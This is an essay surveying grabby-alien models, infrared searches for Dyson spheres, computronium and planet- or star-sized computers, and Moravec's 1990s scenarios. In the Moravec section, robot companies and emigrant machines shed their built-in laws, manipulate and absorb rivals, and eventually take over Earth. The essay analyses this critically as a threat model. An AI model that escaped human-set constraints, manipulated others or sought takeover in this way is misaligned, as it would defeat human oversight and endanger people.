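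"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. If evolution must pass *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing by time *t* rises as *t* to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most advanced life should appear around small, long-lived stars in the distant future. In the model, we are early because grabby civilizations will have filled the universe by then, leaving no room for latecomers.

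The model needs three inputs:

| Input | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | timing of events in Earth's history | about 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How often grabby civilizations appear | today's date, taken as typical of when they start | within about a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion | no alien territory visible in the sky | more than half the speed of light |

The speed estimate relies on a selection effect. If aliens spread slowly, we should see their territory cover large patches of the sky. If they spread at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their expansion, so almost nobody sees them coming. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200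 million to 2 billion years.

These numbers are definite, but they describe something nobody has observed and depend heavily on the assumptions. The puzzle of our early arrival largely disappears if planets around small stars are unsuitable for advanced life. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge this objection but think it assumes that life must follow a path close to Earth's. They also infer how often grabby civilizations appear from a single date, our own, and say their model is probably oversimplified.

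The model doesn't require most civilizations to expand. Hanson and colleagues calculate that quiet civilizations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy. For one to be active there now, assuming each lasts a million years, the ratio would have to exceed ten million to one. They grant that any one civilization may have only a tiny chance of entering a long, rapid expansion, but argue that the few that do could still transform the universe.

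*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption that expansion is visible. Machines might spread while emitting very little that telescopes could detect, in which case an empty-looking sky is weak evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues had partly allowed for this. They wrote that if alien territory looks only slightly different from the rest of the sky, we can no longer infer how fast it is expanding from the lack of sightings, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders instead. Hanson's 1998 colonization model also left room for large regions that look unused.

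### Looking for waste heat

Astronomers have searched for the visible kind of expansion by looking for the waste heat that Dyson predicted. Structures at roughly room temperature would radiate most strongly at wavelengths of around ten micrometres, and NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky in that part of the spectrum.

In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and their colleagues in the G-HAT project, based at Penn State University, published a search of about 100,000 galaxies in the WISE data for any that were unusually bright in the infrared. They found none in which a civilization could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into waste heat. Only 50 were bright enough for the share to exceed 50 per cent, and dust around newly formed stars can produce the same glow.

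This is good evidence against civilizations that enclose nearly every star in their galaxy, at least among the galaxies surveyed, but much weaker evidence against ones that capture less of the starlight. A civilization that captured a tenth of its galaxy's light would use the output of billions of stars and could still have escaped notice. The survey also provides little evidence about grabby aliens that travel at nearly the speed of light, since the model already implies that we would probably see none.

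Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looked for partial Dyson spheres around individual stars. In 2024 Matías Suazo and his colleagues reported a search of about five million stars in our part of the galaxy. They combined WISE data with measurements from the Gaia satellite and an older infrared survey, and compared each star with models of a star partly covered by collectors. They then removed cases that dust, nebulae or bad data could explain, which left seven candidates, all small red stars.

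Three of the seven candidates have since become less interesting. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources very close to them in the sky, and suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were supplying the extra infrared light. In 2025 they published sharper radio images of one of the three, which pointed to a distant galaxy with a feeding black hole at its centre. A few such coincidences are to be expected in a search of five million stars. The other four candidates need the same close study, but unexplained infrared light is only weak evidence of a Dyson sphere.

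Neither search could rule out civilizations that compute inconspicuously in their home systems or save their energy for a colder universe. Both searches would also miss the probes in Tipler's original argument, which need only some of each system's asteroids before moving on. Finding those probes would mean looking in our own solar system. Freitas searched the stable points near the Earth and the Moon in the early 1980s and found nothing. Centauri Dreams describes a more recent proposal to search images of the lunar surface with AI models that have already identified debris from human missions.

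## Computronium and the conversion of matter into computers

People on the Extropians list usually assumed that anyone with the power of a whole star would use it to compute. If minds can run on computers, more computing means more minds or better ones, and every asteroid could be turned into a computer. They called the converted material computronium.

### A word with two meanings

Computronium is matter arranged to compute. In this sense it is a material like steel, which comes in better and worse grades. More strictly, the word means the best possible computer for a given amount of matter, a limit that anything built may fall short of.

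In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of MIT proposed "programmable matter", a block filled with tiny processors that exchange signals only with their neighbours. They modelled it on the cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell repeatedly updates by a fixed rule that depends on the cells next to it. That August, Ivan Amato wrote about such ideas in *Science* under the title "Speculating in Precious Computronium".

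By November 1998 the word "computronium" had reached the Extropians. A member asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined it, describing his use of it as a term for "optimized computational matters". Leitl (1998) replied with a passage from a forthcoming chapter by Margolus, who expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystals of identical elements, because identical parts are easier to design, build, test and control, and any irregularity can go into the program. Margolus thought a small chunk of "this computronium" would outdo all the computers in the world at the time, but he did not claim that it would be the best computer physics allows.

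The two meanings came into conflict in May 2002, when another member, Lee Corbin, asked for a definition. Bradbury (2002), in *Computronium*, credited Robert Freitas with inventing the word on 18 May 1999 and asked whether anyone knew of an earlier use. The next day Leitl named Margolus as the source and quoted Amato's article, in which Margolus imagined a lump of "pure computronium". Leitl himself had also used the word six months before Freitas supposedly invented it.

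Leitl also called the definition in the Extropians' online lexicon incorrect. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for his warnings about AI, had defined computronium as matter turned into the most efficient computer physically possible. He thought a computer made of sliding molecular rods was probably too primitive to qualify. To Leitl, computronium was a general name for certain molecular designs, made of ordinary matter and "not necessarily optimal".

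Bradbury held a third view, that computronium was "semi-optimized special purpose hardware" which its owner might keep rebuilding for new problems. A machine ideal for simulating galaxies may be poor at running neural networks, and rebuilding it takes time, energy and sometimes rare elements. If he was right, the best arrangement of matter depends on what the computer is for.

Yudkowsky's definition included a joke that an Extropian might consider computronium to be matter's "natural state". His meaning, which is stricter than Leitl's, does encourage people to think this way. It implies that an untouched asteroid, which is just an asteroid on Leitl's definition, has not yet become what it could be, and that even a planet already covered in good computers is due for another conversion.

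### How much computing a star can pay for

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found that a computer has to give off heat when it erases information. Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be worked out from the output. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so its earlier value can't be worked out from the result. But the laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state, so the lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules. Erasing one bit produces at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

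The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which would be enough for about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second at 300 K. At 30 K each erasure takes a tenth as much energy, so the same sunlight is enough for ten times as many. But the computer also has to radiate its heat away, and a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. A square metre at 30 K radiates a ten-thousandth of what it would at 300 K, so the computer needs 10,000 times the surface area.

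A shell around the Sun that radiated all its power at 300 K would have a radius of about 1.7 astronomical units (Earth–Sun distances). At 30 K the radius would be about 170 astronomical units, more than five times the distance to Neptune. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, put the solar system's usable material, leaving out the Sun and all hydrogen and helium, at 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms. Spread over the larger shell, this comes to about 20 grams per square metre, a quarter of the weight of office paper.

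Erasures therefore increase only as the fourth root of the surface area, so doubling them takes sixteen times the area. Jason Wright, of the G-HAT survey, pointed out in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) that a large, cold sphere both gets more work out of starlight and needs less work for each computation. He still found "strongly diminishing returns".

In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing and in principle need not give off heat. Sandberg thought large computers would make heavy use of this, but he gave two reasons why they could never avoid erasure entirely. Correcting an error turns several possible wrong states into one right one, which loses information. A computer that learns about the outside world also can't always undo the step of taking in new facts. The Sun's 10⁴⁷ erasures a second therefore limit how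 many mistakes a mind can fix and how much it can forget, but not how much thinking it can do in reversible steps.

Memory has a separate limit. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a bound on how much information can fit in a region of a given size and energy. In Sandberg's version, the number of bits is at most 2.6 × 10⁴³ times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. For one kilogram in a one-litre ball, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Sandberg considered the bound far too generous in practice. If the kilogram consisted entirely of light, it could hold about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, whereas a litre of the molecular memory that Drexler proposed would hold about 5 × 10²⁴.

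Lloyd also derived a limit on speed. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, however many processors shared the work. Ordinary computers are far slower because almost all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it can't be used for computing. Lloyd warned that there was "no guarantee" anyone would ever reach such limits.

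Even so, a civilization would gain far more by approaching Lloyd's limit than by acquiring new territory. Taking every star in the galaxy would multiply one star's resources by about 10¹¹, but the gap between ordinary computers and a kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's limit is vastly larger. Nobody knows how much of that gap engineers could close, but a civilization that wanted more computing would have good reason to try improving its computers before expanding.

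### The Jupiter brain

A Jupiter brain is a computer the size of a planet. Sandberg worked out a detailed example, which Hanson (1999) announced to the Extropians mailing list that December in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*. Sandberg credited an unnamed poster on the list in 1995 with pointing out that a computer gets hotter as it grows, because its volume increases faster than its surface area.

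Heat severely limits the size of a solid computer. A ball that gave off one watt per cubic metre, less than a thousandth of a human body's heat output per unit volume, would reach 1,000 K at a radius of only 170 kilometres. Gravity would also crush the centre of a solid diamond ball with a radius of more than about 9,760 kilometres.

Sandberg's design, "Zeus", is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. It computes almost entirely in reversible steps and stays at 4 K. The processors are grouped into nodes 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in a picosecond, the time one switching step takes. The nodes form an outer layer 1,350 metres thick, like the cortex of a brain. Optical links fill the interior and take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. Fusion reactors outside a protective shield provide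 the power.

Sandberg estimated that Zeus could store up to 10⁴⁷ bits and perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second. The second figure assumes 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, but his dimensions leave room for only about 5 × 10²⁸, a billion times fewer. But he also thought each node would probably contain many processors, which could make his estimate up to a trillion times too low. The figure for operations is therefore little more than a guess. The heat budget is more reliable. At 4 K, Zeus can radiate about ten billion watts, as much as ten large power stations produce, which allows 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second.

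His second design, "Uranos", is a swarm of computers and solar collectors around a sunlike star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It runs at 395 K and turns 30 per cent of the starlight into useful work. Sandberg calculated that it could make 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ erasures a second, but he understated the available power by a factor of about four, and the right figure is about 3 × 10⁴⁶. He also wrote that Uranos could erase 10²² times as many bits as Zeus, but the rates he printed differ by a factor of only about 3 × 10¹³. Neither error changes his conclusion that cold, solid brains suit storage while star-powered swarms suit work that produces a lot of heat. He suggested keeping several Zeus-like brains in orbit outside Uranos as its memory.

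### The Matrioshka brain

Bradbury thought Jupiter brains were obsolete. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, argued that an object the size of Jupiter could not use the whole output of a star without melting. He was right, since Jupiter's surface would have to glow at about 18,000 K to shed that much heat, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. His alternative was the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, which he developed between 1997 and 2000. Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, described such brains as "megascale computers". One would work as follows:

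1. A shell of computers close to the star, built from materials that tolerate great heat, absorbs the starlight and computes with it.
2. The shell gives off its waste heat at a lower temperature than the star's.
3. A larger shell further out absorbs this heat, computes with it and passes it on at a lower temperature still.
4. Further shells repeat the process until the last one releases the heat into space.

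Each shell would use the form of computronium that worked best at its temperature. In 2002 Bradbury gave a temperature range from perhaps 3,000 K down to 10 K. Messages would mostly travel inward, where distances are shorter, while heat flowed outward.

Bradbury estimated that a Matrioshka brain would have 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times the thinking capacity of the human population. With six billion people alive in 1999, that would be equivalent to 6 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ human minds. The Sun's output would supply each of them with about 6 to 60 watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the estimate does not require computers much more efficient than brains.

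### Whether nested shells get more out of a star

Bradbury claimed that a single shell might use about 30 per cent of a star's energy, while nested shells could use 80 to 90 per cent. The 30 per cent figure, which Sandberg also assumed, is close to the efficiency of very good solar cells, but it is not a physical limit. An ideal engine that took in sunlight at 5,800 K and released heat at 300 K could turn about 95 per cent of the energy into work, so a single ideal shell could use more of the star's energy than Bradbury's nested shells.

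The number of bits erased is a better test of nesting than the percentage of starlight used, because computing doesn't use energy up. A computer turns all the power it receives into heat, and in a steady state the next shell gets the full 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts at a lower temperature. Counting percentages makes nesting look better if every layer is inefficient. If each shell used 30 per cent of what the earlier ones had left, five or six shells would use between 83 and 88 per cent, close to Bradbury's figure.

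Suppose a shell at temperature *T* receives power *P* from a source at a higher temperature *S*. An ideal engine can turn a fraction 1 − *T*/*S* of the power into work, and each erasure costs *kT* ln 2. Dividing the work by the cost gives the greatest possible number of erasures per second:

(*P* / *k* ln 2) × (1/*T* − 1/*S*)

For the next shell out, *T* becomes the temperature of the source. When the shells are added up, every temperature in between cancels, which leaves only the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell. For three shells around the Sun, the formula gives:

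| Shell | Temperature | Radius (astronomical units) | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 1,000 K | 0.15 | 3.3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Middle | 300 K | 1.7 | 9.3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Outer | 30 K | 170 | 119.1 × 10⁴⁶ |
| All three together | | | 131.7 × 10⁴⁶ |
| One shell alone | 30 K | 170 | 131.7 × 10⁴⁶ |

The outer shell does about nine-tenths of the erasing and could do all of it without the other two. Wright reached a similar conclusion with a fuller treatment of radiation in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), finding "little to no advantage" in nesting shells for computation. He also found that the best use of a limited amount of material is generally a very small, hot sphere, because a cold one needs much more surface area.

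Inner shells could still be useful because they have shorter signal delays, and a civilization could start computing there long before it finished the outer ones. Real engines are also imperfect, so several stages may get closer to the ideal than one. But a Matrioshka brain still can't exceed the bound set by its coldest layer.

Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space at about 3 K, which limits how cold that layer can usefully be. Sandberg calculated that the best temperature for a shell would be twice that of space, or about 6 K. Around the Sun, such a shell would have a radius of about 4,500 astronomical units, which he considered far too large to be practical. He gave its rate as 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures a second, but his formula gives about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸. That is only about 27 times the rate possible with a 300 K shell, from about seven million times the surface area.

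### Why a mind might stay compact

Large systems can compute more efficiently, but compact ones can think faster because no signal can travel faster than light. Sandberg compared the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one processing step takes. He estimated the ratio at about 1 for a human brain and about 3 for the Internet. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he gave the average signal time between two random points in a sphere of radius *R* as 36*R*/35*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. For Zeus this is about 0.03 seconds, in which one of its nodes could take 30 billion steps.

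A human mind takes about a tenth of a second to act as a whole. Sandberg calculated that a similar mind running at normal speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres across before delays slowed it down. If it ran a million times faster, it would have to fit within 30 metres, and it would experience more than eight million years while waiting for a reply from the nearest star. A mind spread across one of the cold shells in the table would also think slowly, because an average message would take about 19 minutes to cross the 300 K shell and about 31 hours to cross the 30 K shell.

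Sandberg did not think this ruled out large minds. People react quickly because low-level parts of the brain handle most things, and the slower, conscious parts are involved only when needed. A mind the size of a solar system might work the same way, with many levels instead of a few.

Bradbury's designs mostly stay in their home solar system. In "M-Brains trump J-Brains" he measured everything against the power of one star and the elements in one solar system, and he treated delay as a reason to keep messages travelling inward. In 2006 he and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković assumed that advanced civilizations would come to care mainly about processing information, and predicted that they would move towards the outer parts of the galaxy, partly because it is colder there. Such a civilization would be relocating rather than filling the galaxy, and it could abandon the stars it passed.

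A mind that wants to keep having new thoughts doesn't need much territory either. Sandberg discussed Tipler's worry that a mind confined to a finite region must eventually repeat itself, because it can be in only a finite number of states. To avoid this, its memory has to grow at least as fast as a counter of the steps it has taken. This growth is very slow, since a counter that ticked every picosecond for 10¹⁰⁰ years would need fewer than 400 bits.

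A compact mind can still take resources from far away. Accelerating a kilogram of hydrogen to 1 per cent of light speed takes less than 1 per cent of the energy that fusing it would release, so even with wasteful engines, a mind could bring fuel home from other stars and gain far more energy than it spent. Sandberg's third design, "Chronos", is an extreme example. Its builders eject half the stars of a globular cluster and crush most of the rest into a ball with a radius of 100 kilometres. The ball would probably collapse into a black hole, since that much mass does so at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres, and the rapid rotation Sandberg relied on seems unlikely to prevent this. Chronos still illustrates how a very small mind can consume hundreds of thousands of stars.

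The case for staying compact also applies only to single minds. Someone who wanted as many minds as possible, whether or not they could talk to each other, would gain from every new star. Sandberg's paper opens with another reason for growth, which is that wherever parts of a civilization compete for a limited resource, they have a strong incentive to increase the supply. In this argument, competition is the main cause of growth, and the physics of computing only determines what the rivals compete for.

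### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing information takes less energy in the cold, so perhaps an advanced civilization should wait for the universe to cool. In 2017 Sandberg, Ćirković and the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that this might explain why we see no aliens. They called it the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot, dry summers. As the universe expands, its background temperature will fall from about 3 K towards a floor of about 10⁻³⁰ K, which it should approach in a little over a trillion years. By Landauer's formula, a joule saved until then would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today.

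Sandberg and his co-authors assumed that some civilizations matured early, spread over large volumes of space and could defend that territory while dormant. Their hypothesis therefore explains why expanding civilizations might be quiet, but gives no reason to think that civilizations don't expand.

In a 2019 reply, Bennett, Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel argued that the hypothesis wrongly assumes a computer can get rid of disorder only by sending it into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of systems that are still far from equilibrium and can absorb disorder too. Clearing a memory full of random bits is then like exchanging them for blank ones from a stockpile. The exchange rate will still be one for one in a trillion years, so a civilization gains nothing by waiting. Only a civilization that had used up all such systems would have to rely on the background radiation.

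This seems to remove the main reason to wait. But the stockpile is finite and stars use it up as they shine, so a civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would still have a reason to collect what it could.

### When more computing stops being worth it

For many purposes, the value of more computation levels off, though all these calculations treat more as better. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every possibility would need 35 times the computing power to look one move further ahead. Ten times the power would add less than one move. If the program already used a whole star, adding every other star in the galaxy would extend its search by only about seven moves. Better methods can do much more than this, but they are an alternative to acquiring more territory.

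Other goals are easier to satisfy completely. A civilization that wanted to cure its diseases, protect itself from asteroids and prove a list of theorems might finish with most of its star's light unused. Bradbury admitted that nobody had a theory of what advanced intelligences would want to think about, and he didn't expect one until such intelligences existed. Without that theory, we can't assume they would want to think as much as physics allows.

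The value of more computronium need not level off for someone who cares about the number of minds, since the hundred-billionth star that could support a trillion happy lives would be worth as much as the first. Moravec's count of simulated cities is open-ended in the same way. But this is a view about what is good, and a civilization that only wanted answers to its questions could reject it and stop building.

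## Moravec's competing machines in space

Moravec thought that even a civilization that had answered all its questions could not stop building, because its neighbours would not leave it alone. In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, he explained how machines that begin as law-abiding companies on Earth could end up in a contest where faster machines absorb slower ones, even if none of them started out intending to conquer anything.

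### How companies and emigrants become Exes

Moravec's scenario begins around 2050, when robots do all the essential work and run the companies. Humans live on taxes that the companies pay, and since only humans can vote, they set the rates. The companies also get most of their income from human customers, so a company that stops pleasing people goes out of business. As a further safeguard, Moravec wanted to build the law into the companies' software. He suggested an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, perhaps containing all of corporate law, with antitrust rules that make an overgrown company split itself up. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue.

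Two pressures then push companies into space. Voters heavily tax large, dangerous facilities on Earth, while jaded customers keep demanding new products, which take ever larger research projects to invent. An asteroid has sunlight, raw material and no people nearby to endanger. A company lands a small colony there, which builds itself up from local rock and radios new designs home. The colony still works for a parent company that has to please human beings, so the controls on Earth still constrain it.

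The parent company then fails, leaving its research division in space with its factories and intelligence intact but no customers, taxes or head office. Moravec described the result to the science-fiction writer Charles Platt, in *Superhumanism* (1995), as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

Moravec proposed letting people on Earth improve their health, strength and intelligence within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their legal standing as a human, and with it their income, their vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money to set up a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom there. Voters might also allow a person to leave behind a copy of themselves, adjusted to prefer staying on Earth. Moravec called both the emigrants and the orphaned companies "Exes".

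Moravec argued that the built-in laws now stop constraining Ex-companies, because an Ex-company rarely meets the situations its laws cover and keeps redesigning itself without voters to direct the changes. This step is less secure than the others. Moravec had said that a well-made company would be "happy to die" to stay within the law, and such a company should take care not to edit out its respect for the law, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that ended the love. But the argument still works without this step, because Ex-humans never had built-in laws. A company that still obeyed its antitrust rules would have to split up when it grew too large, while the Ex-human on the next asteroid could keep growing.

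Moravec expected the Exes to form something like an ecology. Some would defend territory near the Sun or out among the comets, others would leave for the stars, and parasites would evolve, many from parts of larger beings. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and the winner would use the loser's space, materials, energy and useful thoughts for other goals. Humans who left Earth late would be in particular danger. Moravec compared them to newly hatched turtles scrambling down a beach under swooping birds. He thought some might negotiate good terms for their absorption in advance, like students meeting company recruiters.

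Moravec argued that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter" among Exes, even though they design their own improvements and don't have to wait for lucky mutations. Their foresight is weakest where they need it most, because they have to predict what rivals more complex than themselves will do, and prototypes reveal only short-term problems. Some Exes would therefore make disastrous choices for what looked like excellent reasons, and the survivors would be those who happened to choose well.

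### What changed between *Mind Children* and *Robot*

Five years earlier Moravec had expected almost the opposite. In *After Life* (1989), adapted from his book *Mind Children*, he wrote that intelligent machines would let human culture "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots". Minds would copy themselves, trade memories and combine until it was hard to tell one from another. They would already face overwhelming pressure to adopt each other's talents, but they would not consume one another. The article ends with all the life in the solar system combined into a single "supercivilization" that spreads outward from the Sun. If it met another supercivilization, the two might negotiate a merger, which would require only a way to translate each other's memories.

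Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, keeps the peaceful version. Industry moves into the solar system, Earth becomes a nature preserve subsidized from space, and the machines that expand into the universe share our goals. The Exes first appear in the 1993 essay, alongside its detailed scheme of taxes and built-in laws. Moravec may have introduced them because, once he had explained what would keep robots tame on Earth, he had to account for the ones beyond its reach.

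Moravec kept the wild machines in *Robot*, which appeared in late 1998. Booklist (1998) described its Exes as colonizing space "in a Darwinian process". Moravec's *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* says that "tame" superintelligences might look after humans for a while, but that the future belongs to the "wild" ones. A reviewer for The Globe and Mail at first worried that Moravec, a libertarian in *Mind Children*, had become an authoritarian, but then decided that all his regulations were ways of getting superintelligences into space, where they could compete.

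Moravec's forecasts for Earth grew bleaker during the 1990s. In 1993 he thought that the police clauses might grow into a planetary defence against whatever was evolving further out. By 1995 he told Platt that machines from space would eventually want the planet for their own purposes and that humanity would not last long, although the takeover would be "swift and painless". In *The Senses Have no Future* (1997), which covers much the same ground as the sixth chapter of *Robot*, Moravec called the robots defending Earth "helpless" and suggested that they might carry on as simulated robots defending a simulated Earth.

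This change follows from the 1993 argument that slow entities get eaten. If human voters deliberately keep Earth slow, it is the slowest entity in its region of space. Its defenders then have to win every conflict with opponents that improve faster than they do, because a single defeat is enough for Earth to be eaten.

### Growing without new territory

Moravec predicted in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that an Ex with neighbours on every side would have to make finer use of the matter it holds, because it can't expand without taking something from one of them. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he compares robots at the edge to frontiersmen and says those in the interior are more like white-collar workers in a city. Interior robots have to compete by having more interesting ideas than their neighbours. Inert matter in their bodies would be more useful to them as part of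 a computer, so they gradually convert almost all of themselves into computers.

By 1997 Moravec had a fuller account of how neighbouring robots would compete. On the frontier, they rush to claim territory. Behind it, they compete through "boundary pressure, infiltration and persuasion". A robot that understands matter better than its neighbour may encroach by force or threats, or by convincing promises about the benefits of merging. One that understands minds better might offer useful information, subtly slanted to make the recipient serve the giver's purposes. To avoid losing, every robot has to "grow in place" by repeatedly rebuilding its existing body into smaller, faster parts.

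In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the competition inside the finished cyberspace is mostly commercial. Its inhabitants pay for memory and computing time by selling what they produce. Some convert undeveloped matter into computers, and others work as inventors, agents, bankers or artists. Those who can't cover their costs shrink and disappear, or merge with another venture. A human mind would do badly here, because it would pay to simulate a body and scenery that its competitors do without. Moravec compared it to a person in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To stay solvent, the human mind would drop its simulated body and then buy better mental parts from the AIs, until commercial pressure alone had left nothing human in it.

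In the 1997 essay, Moravec expected a wave of cyberspace spreading from the interior to catch up with the physical robots at the frontier, and the whole to become a bubble of thought growing at nearly the speed of light. Minds could travel by laser at light speed, but only to receivers that the robots had already built, and they would have to persuade or trick the receivers' owners into letting them in.

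### The city calculation

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec also estimated how much room there is for growth in place. He assumed only that engineers would one day store one bit per hundred atoms, which is far below the physical limit.

| Quantity | Moravec's figure |
|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ bits |
| Person with a simulated body and surroundings (a thousand times more) | 10¹⁸ bits |
| City of a million people | 10²⁴ bits |
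| Atoms in the solar system | 10⁵⁶ |
| Bits in the solar system, at 100 atoms each | 10⁵⁴ |
| Cities in the solar system | 10³⁰ |
| Cities in a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars | 10⁴¹ |
| Cities in a visible universe of 10¹¹ galaxies | 10⁵¹ |

The figure in the last line is too small by a factor of ten. Multiplying 10⁴¹ cities per galaxy by 10¹¹ galaxies gives 10⁵², as does multiplying Moravec's count of 10²² stars in the visible universe by 10³⁰ cities per star. The error does not affect his argument.

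His count of atoms matters more, because it includes the Sun, which holds over 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass. Using all those atoms to store cities would mean taking the Sun apart. Sandberg's estimate of the usable material outside the Sun comes to roughly 5 × 10⁵¹ atoms, which would still store about 5 × 10²⁵ cities.

Storing people is also easier than running them. If the 5 × 10³¹ inhabitants of these cities shared all the Sun's light equally, each would get less than a hundred-thousandth of a watt. With computers no more efficient than a 20-watt human brain, each would experience about one second of life a month. Much more efficient computers would help, but the number of people who can live at full speed would still depend on power as well as atoms, so an Ex that had refined all its matter would still have a reason to want its neighbour's sunlight.

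Moravec pointed out that 10³⁰ cities is far more than the number of stars in the visible universe, so an Ex could gain a great deal without taking new territory. But this growth would only delay the fight over territory. In *The Age of Robots*, he wrote that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years. If the population that the solar system could hold grew at the same pace, it would go from eight billion to Moravec's maximum in under two centuries. After that, an Ex surrounded by neighbours could grow only at their expense.

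### What the argument assumes

Exes can prey on one another only if they have rivals within reach. Moravec also wrote that superintelligence could grow "for a very long time" before making the barest mark on the galaxy, but the nearby asteroids would run out much sooner. If a colony of a hundred tonnes doubled its mass every year, it would use up the whole asteroid belt, about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, in about 54 years. Ten such colonies would use it up about three years sooner, and they would all meet at roughly the same time. An Ex could avoid this competition by leaving for another star, but it would have to go early.

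There must also be nobody in space who can keep order. On Earth the companies police each other, though Moravec did not claim this would be easy. When Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to fix a problem created by robots breaking the first set, Moravec agreed that the system was "unstable" and said that everything would depend on how people designed it. Space has no voters to design such a system. The Exes could still form a league and promise to defend any member against absorption, much as the companies do. This would work only if the league stayed stronger than its largest member and its members kept the promise through repeated redesigns.

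Moravec's argument also requires that swallowing one neighbour make an Ex better at swallowing the next. He assumed that more matter makes a more powerful mind and that the more powerful mind nearly always wins. But signal delays may mean that, beyond some point, extra matter supports more minds rather than a better one. A larger Ex also has more parts that could turn into parasites, and Moravec expected large Exes to divide from time to time. If size brought as many problems as advantages, the solar system might settle into a crowd of medium-sized Exes, each too much trouble for the others to swallow.

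Finally, success has to be heritable. Exes multiply more by rebuilding themselves than by having offspring, and one that changed everything about itself each year would keep no traits for selection to favour. Moravec's solution was a two-part mind, with a detailed design that changes often and a "constitution" of basic principles that hardly ever does. Exes with effective constitutions survive and spread, and others copy parts of what worked, so the constitutions act as DNA.

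This makes selection possible, but it may not work well. Selection is reliable when there are many competitors and many rounds, as with bacteria. Moravec's Exes might be as big as planets and live more or less forever, which would mean few competitors and few rounds. If eight of them met in a knockout tournament, and one had a constitution that gave it a 55 per cent chance of beating any of the others, it would win the tournament about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent if it had no advantage. The winner would probably be a lucky Ex with an ordinary constitution. Moravec half conceded this when he called the survivors "the lucky few". There is good reason to expect that some Exes will absorb others, but less reason to expect the winners to have any particular character.

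### Reputation, trade and mergers

Moravec told Platt that warfare among the Exes would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". In *The Age of Robots* he expected them to use superintelligent foresight to settle most conflicts through surrenders, compromises, joint ventures and mergers that benefit both sides. They would also trade inventions, skills and even whole personalities.

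Moravec considered reputation very important. A human can keep up personal relationships with about two hundred people, but an Ex could remember how billions of others had behaved. Since Exes may live forever, one that cheated today might find nobody willing to deal with it for a million years. He thought ex-humans would probably stay decent for this reason and out of habit, and asked why one would choose to become a psychopath.

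Most of this limits violence without limiting growth. A merger leaves one entity holding the territory of two. Trade makes both partners richer, so both can build more. A spotless reputation helps an Ex borrow, form alliances and buy out its neighbours, and on Earth some very large companies have grown mainly by paying their bills and making friendly takeovers of competitors. Moravec even listed surrender among the mutually beneficial outcomes. It probably does benefit an Ex that would otherwise lose everything, but its neighbour still gains the asteroid, as it would have by fighting.

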